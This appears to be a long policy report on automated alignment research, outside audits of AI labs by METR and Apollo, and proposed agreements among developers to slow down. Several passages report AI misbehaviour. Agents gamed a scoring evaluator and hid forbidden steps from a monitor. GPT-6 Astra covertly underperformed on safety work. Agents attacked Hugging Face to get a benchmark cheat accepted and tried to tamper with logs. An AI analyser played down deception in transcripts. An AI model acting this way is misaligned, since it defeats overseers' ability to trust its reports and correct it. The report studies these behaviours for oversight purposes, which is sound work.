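For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their findings but never saw the test questions. They were also forbidden to copy behaviour from a stronger model, so any gain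 had to come from the method.

The evaluator scored each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that is honest 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests scored this way, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which is lower when a method neglects one test. With two tests, closing 80% of one gap and 5% of the other gives a geometric mean of 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5%. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

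On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had not optimised for. The gains also appeared in models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool, the chosen methods reduced almost every failure.

The agents reduced the failures without eliminating them, as "mitigate" in the title implies. When the team tested which parts of its setup mattered, the complete setup closed between 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

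Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, after up to eight hours of work each. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

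Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and the team took the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents could outperform them with a low score. A fairer test would give people the same chips and several days to experiment.

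The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that came closer to this. In five to seven days of work on an open problem in AI safety, Claude models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Two people are too few to represent the profession, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips for training. One human researcher, paid $150 an hour, cost up to $1,200 for a single idea.

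The team also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For failures of this kind, a developer should therefore have its alignment experts build and check the tests instead of suggesting methods to the agents.

The agents mostly applied remedies already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one standard family of techniques. This is efficient where a known remedy exists, but it gives little reason to expect them to solve a problem for which researchers have no good approach.

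In a trial on a frontier model, the team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Sixty hours is encouraging for a developer with weeks to spare. However, the agent had been optimising for that same audit, whereas Anthropic's alignment training had broader aims, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an AI system could align a successor a full generation ahead of it.

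Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden step so the automated reviewer would miss it. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

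An agent can also do poor work without cheating. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra tended to do less of the work on safety research than on comparable capabilities research, often without telling the user, though the company had no evidence of a deliberate strategy. A developer should therefore measure how well a model does alignment work specifically and repeat some tasks with a different model. Otherwise researchers may abandon a sound idea because an agent made a poor attempt at it.

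For a known failure with good tests, a developer could probably have a promising method within a week and check it on a larger model within another two weeks. If the developer has to build and validate the tests first, the work would more likely take one to two months. Failures that appear only when an agent works for days will take longer, because each attempt takes days to evaluate.

### When nobody can check the answer

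The most serious objection concerns alignment work that has no good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. They set aside sabotage by the agents and research failures that everyone recognizes. They argue that even without sabotage, the agents could produce research and an overall safety assessment that look convincing but contain critical errors. The developer would then go ahead with a misaligned model, confident that it was aligned.

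The argument is that alignment includes important tasks without a clear standard of success, and many of these are hard for people to supervise, so the research will contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Extra reviewers help less when errors are systematic. If ten reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they share the blind spot that produced the error, all ten may miss it half the time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and judged the suspected cheating, so a weakness in that model could have affected all three stages.

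Chen and colleagues respond by limiting the agents to failures with tests fixed in advance, so an agent can't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper. This is a good answer for those failures, but people still have to decide which failures to test and whether the tests represent real use. When the agents optimised a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The process would also miss a dangerous tendency that has no test yet, and the paper lists unknown failures first among the ways this kind of research could go wrong.

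Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because one person, spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods, would need about 40 working weeks to read them all. In practice, people would examine only the best few. Anthropic had trouble with human review on a smaller scale when its staff dismissed some warnings about RL environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

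A developer can at least measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, such as a leaked test question or a faulty comparison, in a sample of alignment results and counting how many they find. If they catch 60% of the planted errors, the developer should not assume that the remaining work is free of errors. It can also use models from different families as reviewers and have outsiders check the most important results. Planted errors only resemble mistakes that somebody has thought of, so a high detection rate would not rule out the deeper errors that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

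Slow feedback is a related problem. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests already existed. They warn that harder failures may take many long runs to observe, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running. This might save some time, though researchers would still have to check its predictions against long runs.

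Critics also disagree with Anthropic about how much of the problem careful engineering can solve. Mowshowitz says Amodei believes that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, a developer could solve every checkable problem on its list and still be unready to train a much stronger model.

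Developers should still do the checkable work, because reward hacking and poor security are dangerous in themselves. But they should be strict about how they use the results. Lower rates of ten known failures are evidence only about those failures, and a developer that presents them as proof that its next model is aligned would be making the mistake that Bowkis and colleagues predict.

### Whether alignment work speeds up capabilities

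The other common objection is that alignment research makes models better at everything, including AI research. This is clearly true in part. When Anthropic's staff repaired broken training tasks, they removed a cause of misbehaviour and also gave the next model better training. With the automated method of Chen and colleagues, a developer could switch the same agents to capabilities research by replacing the alignment tests with coding tests.

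In the compute example, suppose half of the compute that the developer moves to alignment still helps capabilities as much as it did before. Capability output then falls by about 7% instead of 14%. If all of it does, capability output does not fall. In both cases, alignment output still rises by a factor of 2.4. Spillover therefore weakens the case for reallocation as a way to slow capabilities progress, but leaves the case for it as a way to catch up on safety mostly intact.

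A stronger objection would be that alignment work might speed up capabilities more than the work it replaced. This is possible when a developer would hand more research to AI if the AI were more reliable. An agent that follows instructions faithfully and reports its mistakes could take over jobs that people now do, which would raise the acceleration factor. A developer should therefore favour projects that help people detect and contain bad behaviour, such as monitoring, tests for hidden goals and protection of model weights. These can also make a developer more willing to rely on AI, but they do less to improve the models.

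The same distinction could narrow the exemption for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. During those 14 days, researchers could use the new model for testing and monitoring, but not to improve training methods, even when the stated purpose is alignment.

### Rewarding developers that move effort

A developer gives up some capability progress when it moves research effort to alignment, but governments could make the move more attractive. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer passed a threshold, the government would create incentives for it to move talent and compute out of those activities.

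The resources could go to safety or to spreading existing AI. Safety work includes making models safer and helping society withstand new AI capabilities, for example by strengthening its cyber and biological defences. Spreading existing AI would involve giving customers more computing power and developing new applications.

IFP presents this as a way for people with very different forecasts to agree. People who doubt that AI will speed up research give up little by accepting a threshold they think no developer will reach, and people who expect rapid acceleration get a response that takes effect when it is needed. IFP also wants policies that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and a reward does that better than an appeal to conscience.

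The reward might not need to be large. In the compute example, a 14% fall in capability output over three months sets a developer back about 13 days at its own pace, less than a third of Anthropic's six-week delay. Tax relief, government contracts or access to secure computing facilities could plausibly offset that loss.

A company that moved its research chips to serving customers would slow its automated research and earn more money, but this would not help align its next model. Many developers would make that move without any reward. A government worried about alignment should therefore reserve most of the incentive for safety work, and allow wider deployment without subsidising it.

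Developers could also collect the reward by relabeling other work as alignment. If monitoring with OpenAI's 20% overhead covered half of a developer's research compute, it would use extra compute equal to a tenth of the original total. The developer could count this as alignment and report a much larger share than before without starting any new research projects. Monitoring is valuable and may deserve support, but the rules should count it separately.

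A workable scheme would pay only for effort above the developer's average over, for example, the previous year, and would measure that effort from computing logs and staff records. It would also require the increase to last for a minimum period, because a company could otherwise move chips to alignment only for the week of an inspection. Officials would have to settle these definitions before a developer met the threshold. If they began negotiating afterwards, they might not finish within the three months when a sixfold increase in alignment compute would do the most good.

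## Outside audits

In an outside audit, an independent organisation examines evidence that only the developer holds and publishes its judgement. If a government pays a developer to move effort to alignment, for example, an auditor can check the computing logs to see whether it has. Without an audit, the government has to rely on the developer's own account, as do officials who receive a notice and rivals who hear about a pause. Research continues during an audit, so the results help only if they arrive in time to change a decision.

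METR carried out most of the relevant audits of 2026, so any estimate of how long an audit takes depends heavily on one nonprofit and the few developers that gave it access.

### From the question to the published report

The developer and the auditor first agree on the questions to answer. At Anthropic, METR set out to determine whether the company's internal capabilities were growing faster, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from going further. These questions closely match the conditions of Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, so Cotra could compare the study directly with the company's policy.

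This step also determines what the auditor will not investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to seven questions, none of them about how the agents' behaviour arose.

The two sides then negotiate which data, models and staff the auditor can access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may still make redactions. The top tier gives the evaluator similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

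Control over the published text is harder to agree on. According to the same story, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The difficulty is real, since a detail about how a developer trained a model can be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of a risk. The agreements of 2026 dealt with it in different ways:

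| Audit | What the developer may remove or block | What the auditor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Sensitive details, or the entire review | That Anthropic made redactions |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend on them |
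| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrowly defined details, with no veto over findings on risk | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

*Publication terms for four audits.*

Next the auditor collects data and interviews staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR's material for the acceleration study included benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff contributed to which advances. The scope of the interviews was fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information.

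This step also takes up the company's time. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who it believes know more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. They met with METR often and spent substantial time gathering and analyzing data. After a trigger, the company would need the same two people to advise its leadership.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the clearest timetable for the remaining steps. METR received Anthropic's confidential material on 6 March 2026, sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March, and sent a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one on the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic planned to make. METR published both on 8 May.

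Analysis and drafting took 39 of those 63 days. Discussing the draft, revising it and clearing it for publication took the other 24, although Anthropic removed nothing. In the acceleration study, only seven days passed between the end of METR's work at Anthropic and publication, even though the company had to check a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic probably checked much of the text while METR was still working.

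Analysis is therefore usually the longest step once an auditor has access. Negotiation can take as long or longer, but the developer and auditor can finish it before the developer meets a trigger. They can sign a confidentiality agreement, set up accounts and laptops, list the data the auditor will receive, and set a deadline for the company's check. The auditor can also test its methods on older models so that it only has to add the newest scores. Interviews with staff about a new model have to wait until the model exists.

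### How long the audits of 2026 took

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February risk report | METR receives confidential material, 6 March | Publication, 8 May | 63 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, 20 July | Publication, 26 August | 37 |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | Work at the company begins, 12 August | Publication, 5 November | 85 |
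| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Pledge, 12 September | Announcement of METR's access, 15 October | 33 |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Pledge, 12 September | Contracts, 16 November | 65 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Contracts, 16 November | Planned end, mid-March 2027 | About 120 |

*Durations of audits and of the negotiations before them.*

A developer and an auditor that began negotiating on the day of a trigger would need one to two months to agree on access, judging by the two pledges. A study as deep as METR's would then take almost three more months. If Anthropic had started this process on 10 November, the results would have come out between 8 March and 9 April, probably after the next generation of models had arrived. By then, at an acceleration factor of 2, AI would have made as much progress as it would have made in eight to ten months at the old pace.

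An investigation on the scale of the Hugging Face one would have been ready by 17 December. The comparison is optimistic because heavy public pressure after the attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to let investigators in quickly.

An auditor already working inside the company under agreed rules could probably answer a narrow question in two to three weeks, though nobody has published an audit that fast. The estimate is based on the 19 days METR needed to list its disagreements with the February report and the six days investigators spent at OpenAI after the attack.

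Anthropic's planned 14-day waiting period would end before any of the audits in the table could be finished, so at most an embedded team could report privately within it. An inquiry like the Hugging Face one would fit into the 60 days at the lower end of Amodei's proposal, but METR's review of the February report would take three days too long. METR's acceleration study would fit into 90 days only if negotiations had finished before the period began, and Anthropic would then have five days to act on the results. Apollo's assessment would take longer than 90 days. A legislature that wants outsiders to study each model during the waiting period should therefore also require a standing agreement with an auditor.

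### What an audit can settle

The February review shows that an outsider can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried very little risk of automating research. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

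Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. This could bias the results, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

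Another of METR's objections, which turned out to be more important, was that Anthropic had treated evidence against full automation as enough to consider the risk low. METR argued that AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction, and that this could also be dangerous. Six months after METR published this objection, Anthropic met its threshold through acceleration, without full automation.

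METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a major research field. The delay helped METR because it allowed evidence from public use to accumulate. An auditor would have no such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

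The same delay made the review less useful for decisions. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and the review followed 92 days later, on 8 May. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but Anthropic had released a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. METR noted that its conclusion did not apply to the newer model.

An auditor that keeps receiving new data can avoid this problem. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models shortly before or during METR's study of the company's pace, and METR included their scores. According to Infobae, METR said this was why its acceleration figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published with a Haiku model. A review tied to a fixed report would have missed the later models.

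An audit can also show whether a company's public statements match its private evidence. After reading both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and other confidential data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat quoted it. METR could also rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Auditors can answer a question like that fairly directly from a company's logs.

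Questions about the future are harder to answer, however much access an auditor has. METR kept revising its view of possible bottlenecks, and its researchers remained unsure how to interpret the evidence. More access might have reduced their uncertainty, but Anthropic's own researchers had that access and were also unsure.

### What redaction takes away

The public version of the acceleration study lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

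The main loss from the redactions is that outsiders can redo only part of the analysis. The public version includes scores on Anthropic's capability index, so outsiders could try different break dates and argue that the doubling was partly a one-off jump. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the pace will keep rising.

Mowshowitz infers that METR published the arguments it was allowed to make and that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger. This is plausible, since METR called the missing evidence the most informative. But informative evidence can point in several directions, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence does.

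McCandlish defended the redactions partly as a way to avoid speeding up rivals, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off.

His concern about rivals deserves some weight. Suppose a rival with an acceleration factor of 1.4 learned enough from a public audit report to reach 2. Over the next year, it would make about seven more baseline months of progress than it otherwise would have. Most of the report's readers could not undo that much harm.

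But the argument applies only to readers who build frontier models or might pass the material to someone who does. Anthropic could show the full report to a second auditor or a few officials under confidentiality rules. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see it. A second reader could at least check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, even if they could not fix every weakness in the analysis.

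METR has reviewed Anthropic's own reports as an outside auditor. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could compare them. There is no public sign that anyone has done a similar review of METR's acceleration study.

The two sides could also reduce the need for redaction by agreeing beforehand on the form of the results. A ratio reveals less than the figures behind it. For example, METR could publish that compute for experiments had grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 without giving the number of chips or what researchers did with them. Anthropic might still object to some ratios, but arguing about ten planned figures would be easier than arguing about a finished 100-page report.

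### How far the embedded evaluators have got

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They do not have to negotiate for each document, and may notice problems that nobody anticipated when writing the contract.

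Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team has six members, according to NDTV, and has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

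Anthropic's other partnerships are at an earlier stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest tier of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

By 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had given the embedded evaluators access, but METR had listed no assessment by them among its publications. The acceleration study was a separate project that began well before the pledge, as McCandlish pointed out.

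OpenAI took about a month longer to reach its first agreements. On 16 November it signed with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

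METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI describes these first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards. That focus makes sense after a year of runaway agents, but if OpenAI announced next month that AI had sharply accelerated its research, it would probably have to negotiate a new agreement before any of the four could check the claim. Adding the benchmark scores and training dates of internal models to METR's existing access would be a simple way to prepare.

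### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz approves of the organisations OpenAI chose and is glad it signed with them voluntarily, but he concludes the contracts do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. An employee who found something odd in a training log could follow it into another team's files, whereas an assessor with a fixed list of resources might need permission to do so.

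OpenAI presented the contracts as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. It did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating from that stronger pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

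The most restrictive published term covers conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Part of this rule seems reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken and a careful auditor would check a serious claim before publishing it anyway. But some facts exist only in people's memories, such as whether a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting. To publish such a fact, Apollo might have to ask the company to confirm it, which could reveal who had spoken. Employees who foresee this may say less. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if the auditor can use what it hears without exposing the speaker.

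OpenAI's contracts have a clear advantage over the terms of METR's February review at Anthropic, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding makes it look bad. It remains to be seen whether OpenAI will accept that limit when evidence is both confidential and embarrassing.

### A fast answer or a thorough one

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example of a quick and narrow audit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but the data proved too limited and OpenAI invited the team back twice.

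Even in that time, the investigators improved the public account of the attack. According to early reports, the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking benchmark. The investigators found that within four hours the agents already had a cheat that worked on every task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and even tried to tamper with the logs (Greenblatt, 2026). A safeguard that only hid the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

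The investigation was severely limited, however. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, although related activity had begun earlier. It had also deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could not test how it behaved in other situations.

The investigators also had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so they used AI to analyse them. OpenAI covered the cost, which was about $400,000 at normal prices. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught this, but a similar model might have played down other cases in transcripts they never read.

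METR had anticipated some of these problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal METR made that July, before it finished the investigation. A full inquiry would include running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

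A developer that has just met a trigger should start with a narrow audit, because it may begin its next large training run or give its staff a better model before a deep study is finished. At an acceleration factor of 2, the developer would make as much progress during a two-week audit as it used to make in four weeks. It would make more than five and a half months' worth of progress at the old pace during a study as long as METR's, which took 85 days, and about a year's worth in the time between OpenAI's pledge and the planned end of Apollo's work.

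The best argument against a fast audit is that it could reach a confident but wrong conclusion. The quickest evidence to collect at Anthropic was the staff's own estimate that they were 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR's view of bottlenecks also changed, so its answer after two weeks might have differed from its answer after eleven.

This is a good reason to restrict a fast audit to questions the auditors can answer from records. An embedded team could check whether a company's acceleration figure includes every internal model, which of those models staff already use for research, and whether a postponed training run has begun. Someone with access to the computing logs could probably confirm Anthropic's pre-training delay within days. The auditors could publish those answers first, then examine causes and forecasts.

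A short audit could also check Anthropic's determination of 10 November. The company relied on what it expected from future models, and METR has already seen forecasts for one of them. METR could compare those forecasts with the threshold and say publicly whether they support the determination, without publishing the forecasts.

### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that chooses its auditor can avoid the strictest one, or stop inviting an auditor that embarrasses it. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it accepts model access and computing credits, and could do little of this work without them. That dependence can influence an auditor even if the company makes no threats.

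Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Its researchers may still do excellent work, but readers should treat their findings more as help with OpenAI's engineering than as an independent assessment.

There are also very few qualified auditors. METR has a team at Anthropic, has two assessments planned at OpenAI, and reviews risk reports. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it may be shorter of experienced people than of money. If several developers met their triggers in the same quarter, some would probably have to wait or accept an inexperienced auditor.

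Secrets shared with auditors could be stolen from them. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that knows how several developers speed up their research is an attractive target. Anthropic reduces the risk by giving METR's embedded team company hardware. A strict rule would require raw evidence to stay on the developer's machines even while the auditor writes its report.

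Finally, a developer can ignore a critical audit. To prevent this, it could commit in advance to holding off on a specific decision, such as starting the next pre-training run, until the auditor answers, and set a deadline for that answer. The deadline keeps a slow audit from becoming an indefinite pause and gives the developer a reason to hand over data promptly. If the auditor reports at the deadline that it has not seen enough to answer, the run should not start just because the deadline has passed.

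## Agreements among developers on compute and pace

If an auditor can confirm that one developer has slowed down, its rivals can more easily agree to do the same. An agreement could slow all frontier AI development, which no single company's pause can do. But it takes longer to arrange, and some versions may be illegal in the United States.

### Why each developer fears slowing alone

A developer may prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still race, because its worst outcome is to slow down while a rival doesn't. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

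A small table with invented payoffs shows the problem for two equally capable developers, A and B:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

*Payoffs without verification or penalties.*

If developer B slows, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

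Now suppose they agree to slow down for six months, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. Let d be the share of the six months that passes before that happens. The cheat gets 4 for that share of the time and 1 for the rest:

payoff from cheating = 4d + (1 − d) = 1 + 3d

Cheating earns more than the 3 points from an honest slowdown only if d is above two thirds, which means the cheating must stay hidden for more than four months. Verification that detects it sooner therefore makes slowing the best response to a rival that slows.

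Detection does not remove the need for trust, because an honest developer still loses ground before it discovers the cheating. With these payoffs, A should slow down only if it thinks the chance of B complying exceeds d / (2(1 − d)). This threshold is 10% if detection takes one month and 50% if it takes three. The more a developer gains by racing alone, the sooner cheating must be detected. If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, the developers would have to catch a cheat within about 40 days.

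A government can change the payoffs by fining developers that race. With a 2-point fine, racing alone brings 2 and racing together brings −1, so slowing is better whatever the rival does. Any expected fine above 1 point is enough, but if officials catch only half of the developers that race, the actual fine has to exceed 2 points. The developers no longer need to trust each other, though each must trust the government to treat its rivals the same way.

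Voluntary compliance becomes less certain as the number of companies grows. A developer with four rivals, each 90% likely to comply, faces about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them cheats.

### Five agreements, from easy to hard

| Agreement | What someone must measure | Who could check | Time to set up the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | Whether each company reports incidents and dangerous findings promptly | Evaluators who can read internal incident logs | Two to four weeks |
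| Matching waiting periods | When training ended, and who then used the model for research | Embedded evaluators | One to two months |
| A minimum share of compute for alignment | Chip-hours spent on each type of work | Auditors with access to job records | Two to four months |
| A cap on the largest training run | Total computing operations per model | Auditors, with rough outside checks from power use | Three to six months |
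| A joint pause | Every activity that must stop, at every company | Auditors at all the companies and their data centres | Six months or more |

*Possible agreements among rival developers.*

The times are rough estimates based on the one to two months that Anthropic and OpenAI needed to give outside evaluators access, with more time added where companies would first have to agree on definitions.

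Developers already share some warnings. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common standard for grading the severity of jailbreaks. After a trigger, a more useful warning would be that a certain training method had made a model deceptive, or that agents had found a way out of widely used sandbox software. Rivals cannot tell when a company withholds a warning, so someone inside each company has to compare the incidents it logged with the warnings it sent. Sharing warnings would not slow any developer down, but it would give companies some practice in relying on each other.

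Matching Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be the easiest limit on pace. To check compliance, an evaluator needs the date training ended and the record of who used the model. Deciding which models must wait is harder. If every company has to wait whenever it beats its own previous model, companies behind the frontier lose time on models that don't advance it. The leader is unlikely to accept a rule that applies only to models that beat the best existing one, because the other companies could catch up without waiting.

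Developers that agree to spend a minimum share of their compute on alignment need a common definition of alignment work. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a blunter limit, under which developers would use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research of all kinds. This limit is easier to check because auditors need only separate research from customer traffic.

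A cap on the share of compute used for research could also slow research considerably. If a developer that now uses 60% of its compute for research cut that to 20%, it would lose two thirds of its research compute. If output grows with the square root of compute, it would fall by about 42%, and an acceleration factor of 2 would drop to about 1.2. But if the company's total compute triples within a year, 20% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, and the slowdown ends. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the percentage every year or limit the absolute amount of research compute.

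A cap on the largest training run is also weak because it doesn't limit improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's 81-fold example, a cap that stopped the growth in computing power would still leave the 27-fold gain from algorithms. That is three quarters of the progress on a logarithmic scale, so the acceleration factor would fall only from 2 to 1.5. Before the acceleration, the same cap would have halved the pace. A cap therefore slows progress less when more of the speed-up comes from automated research. The cap should also count all the training that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning, or developers will keep adding to old models instead of starting new ones.

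According to Felstead, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet safety thresholds set beforehand.

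The plan would need a different test after an AI research automation trigger, because that trigger concerns the pace of research more than any one model's abilities. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's acceleration factor suggests how much companies could disagree about whether the condition for a pause had been met, so the agreement would have to name someone to decide that.

### What anyone can check today

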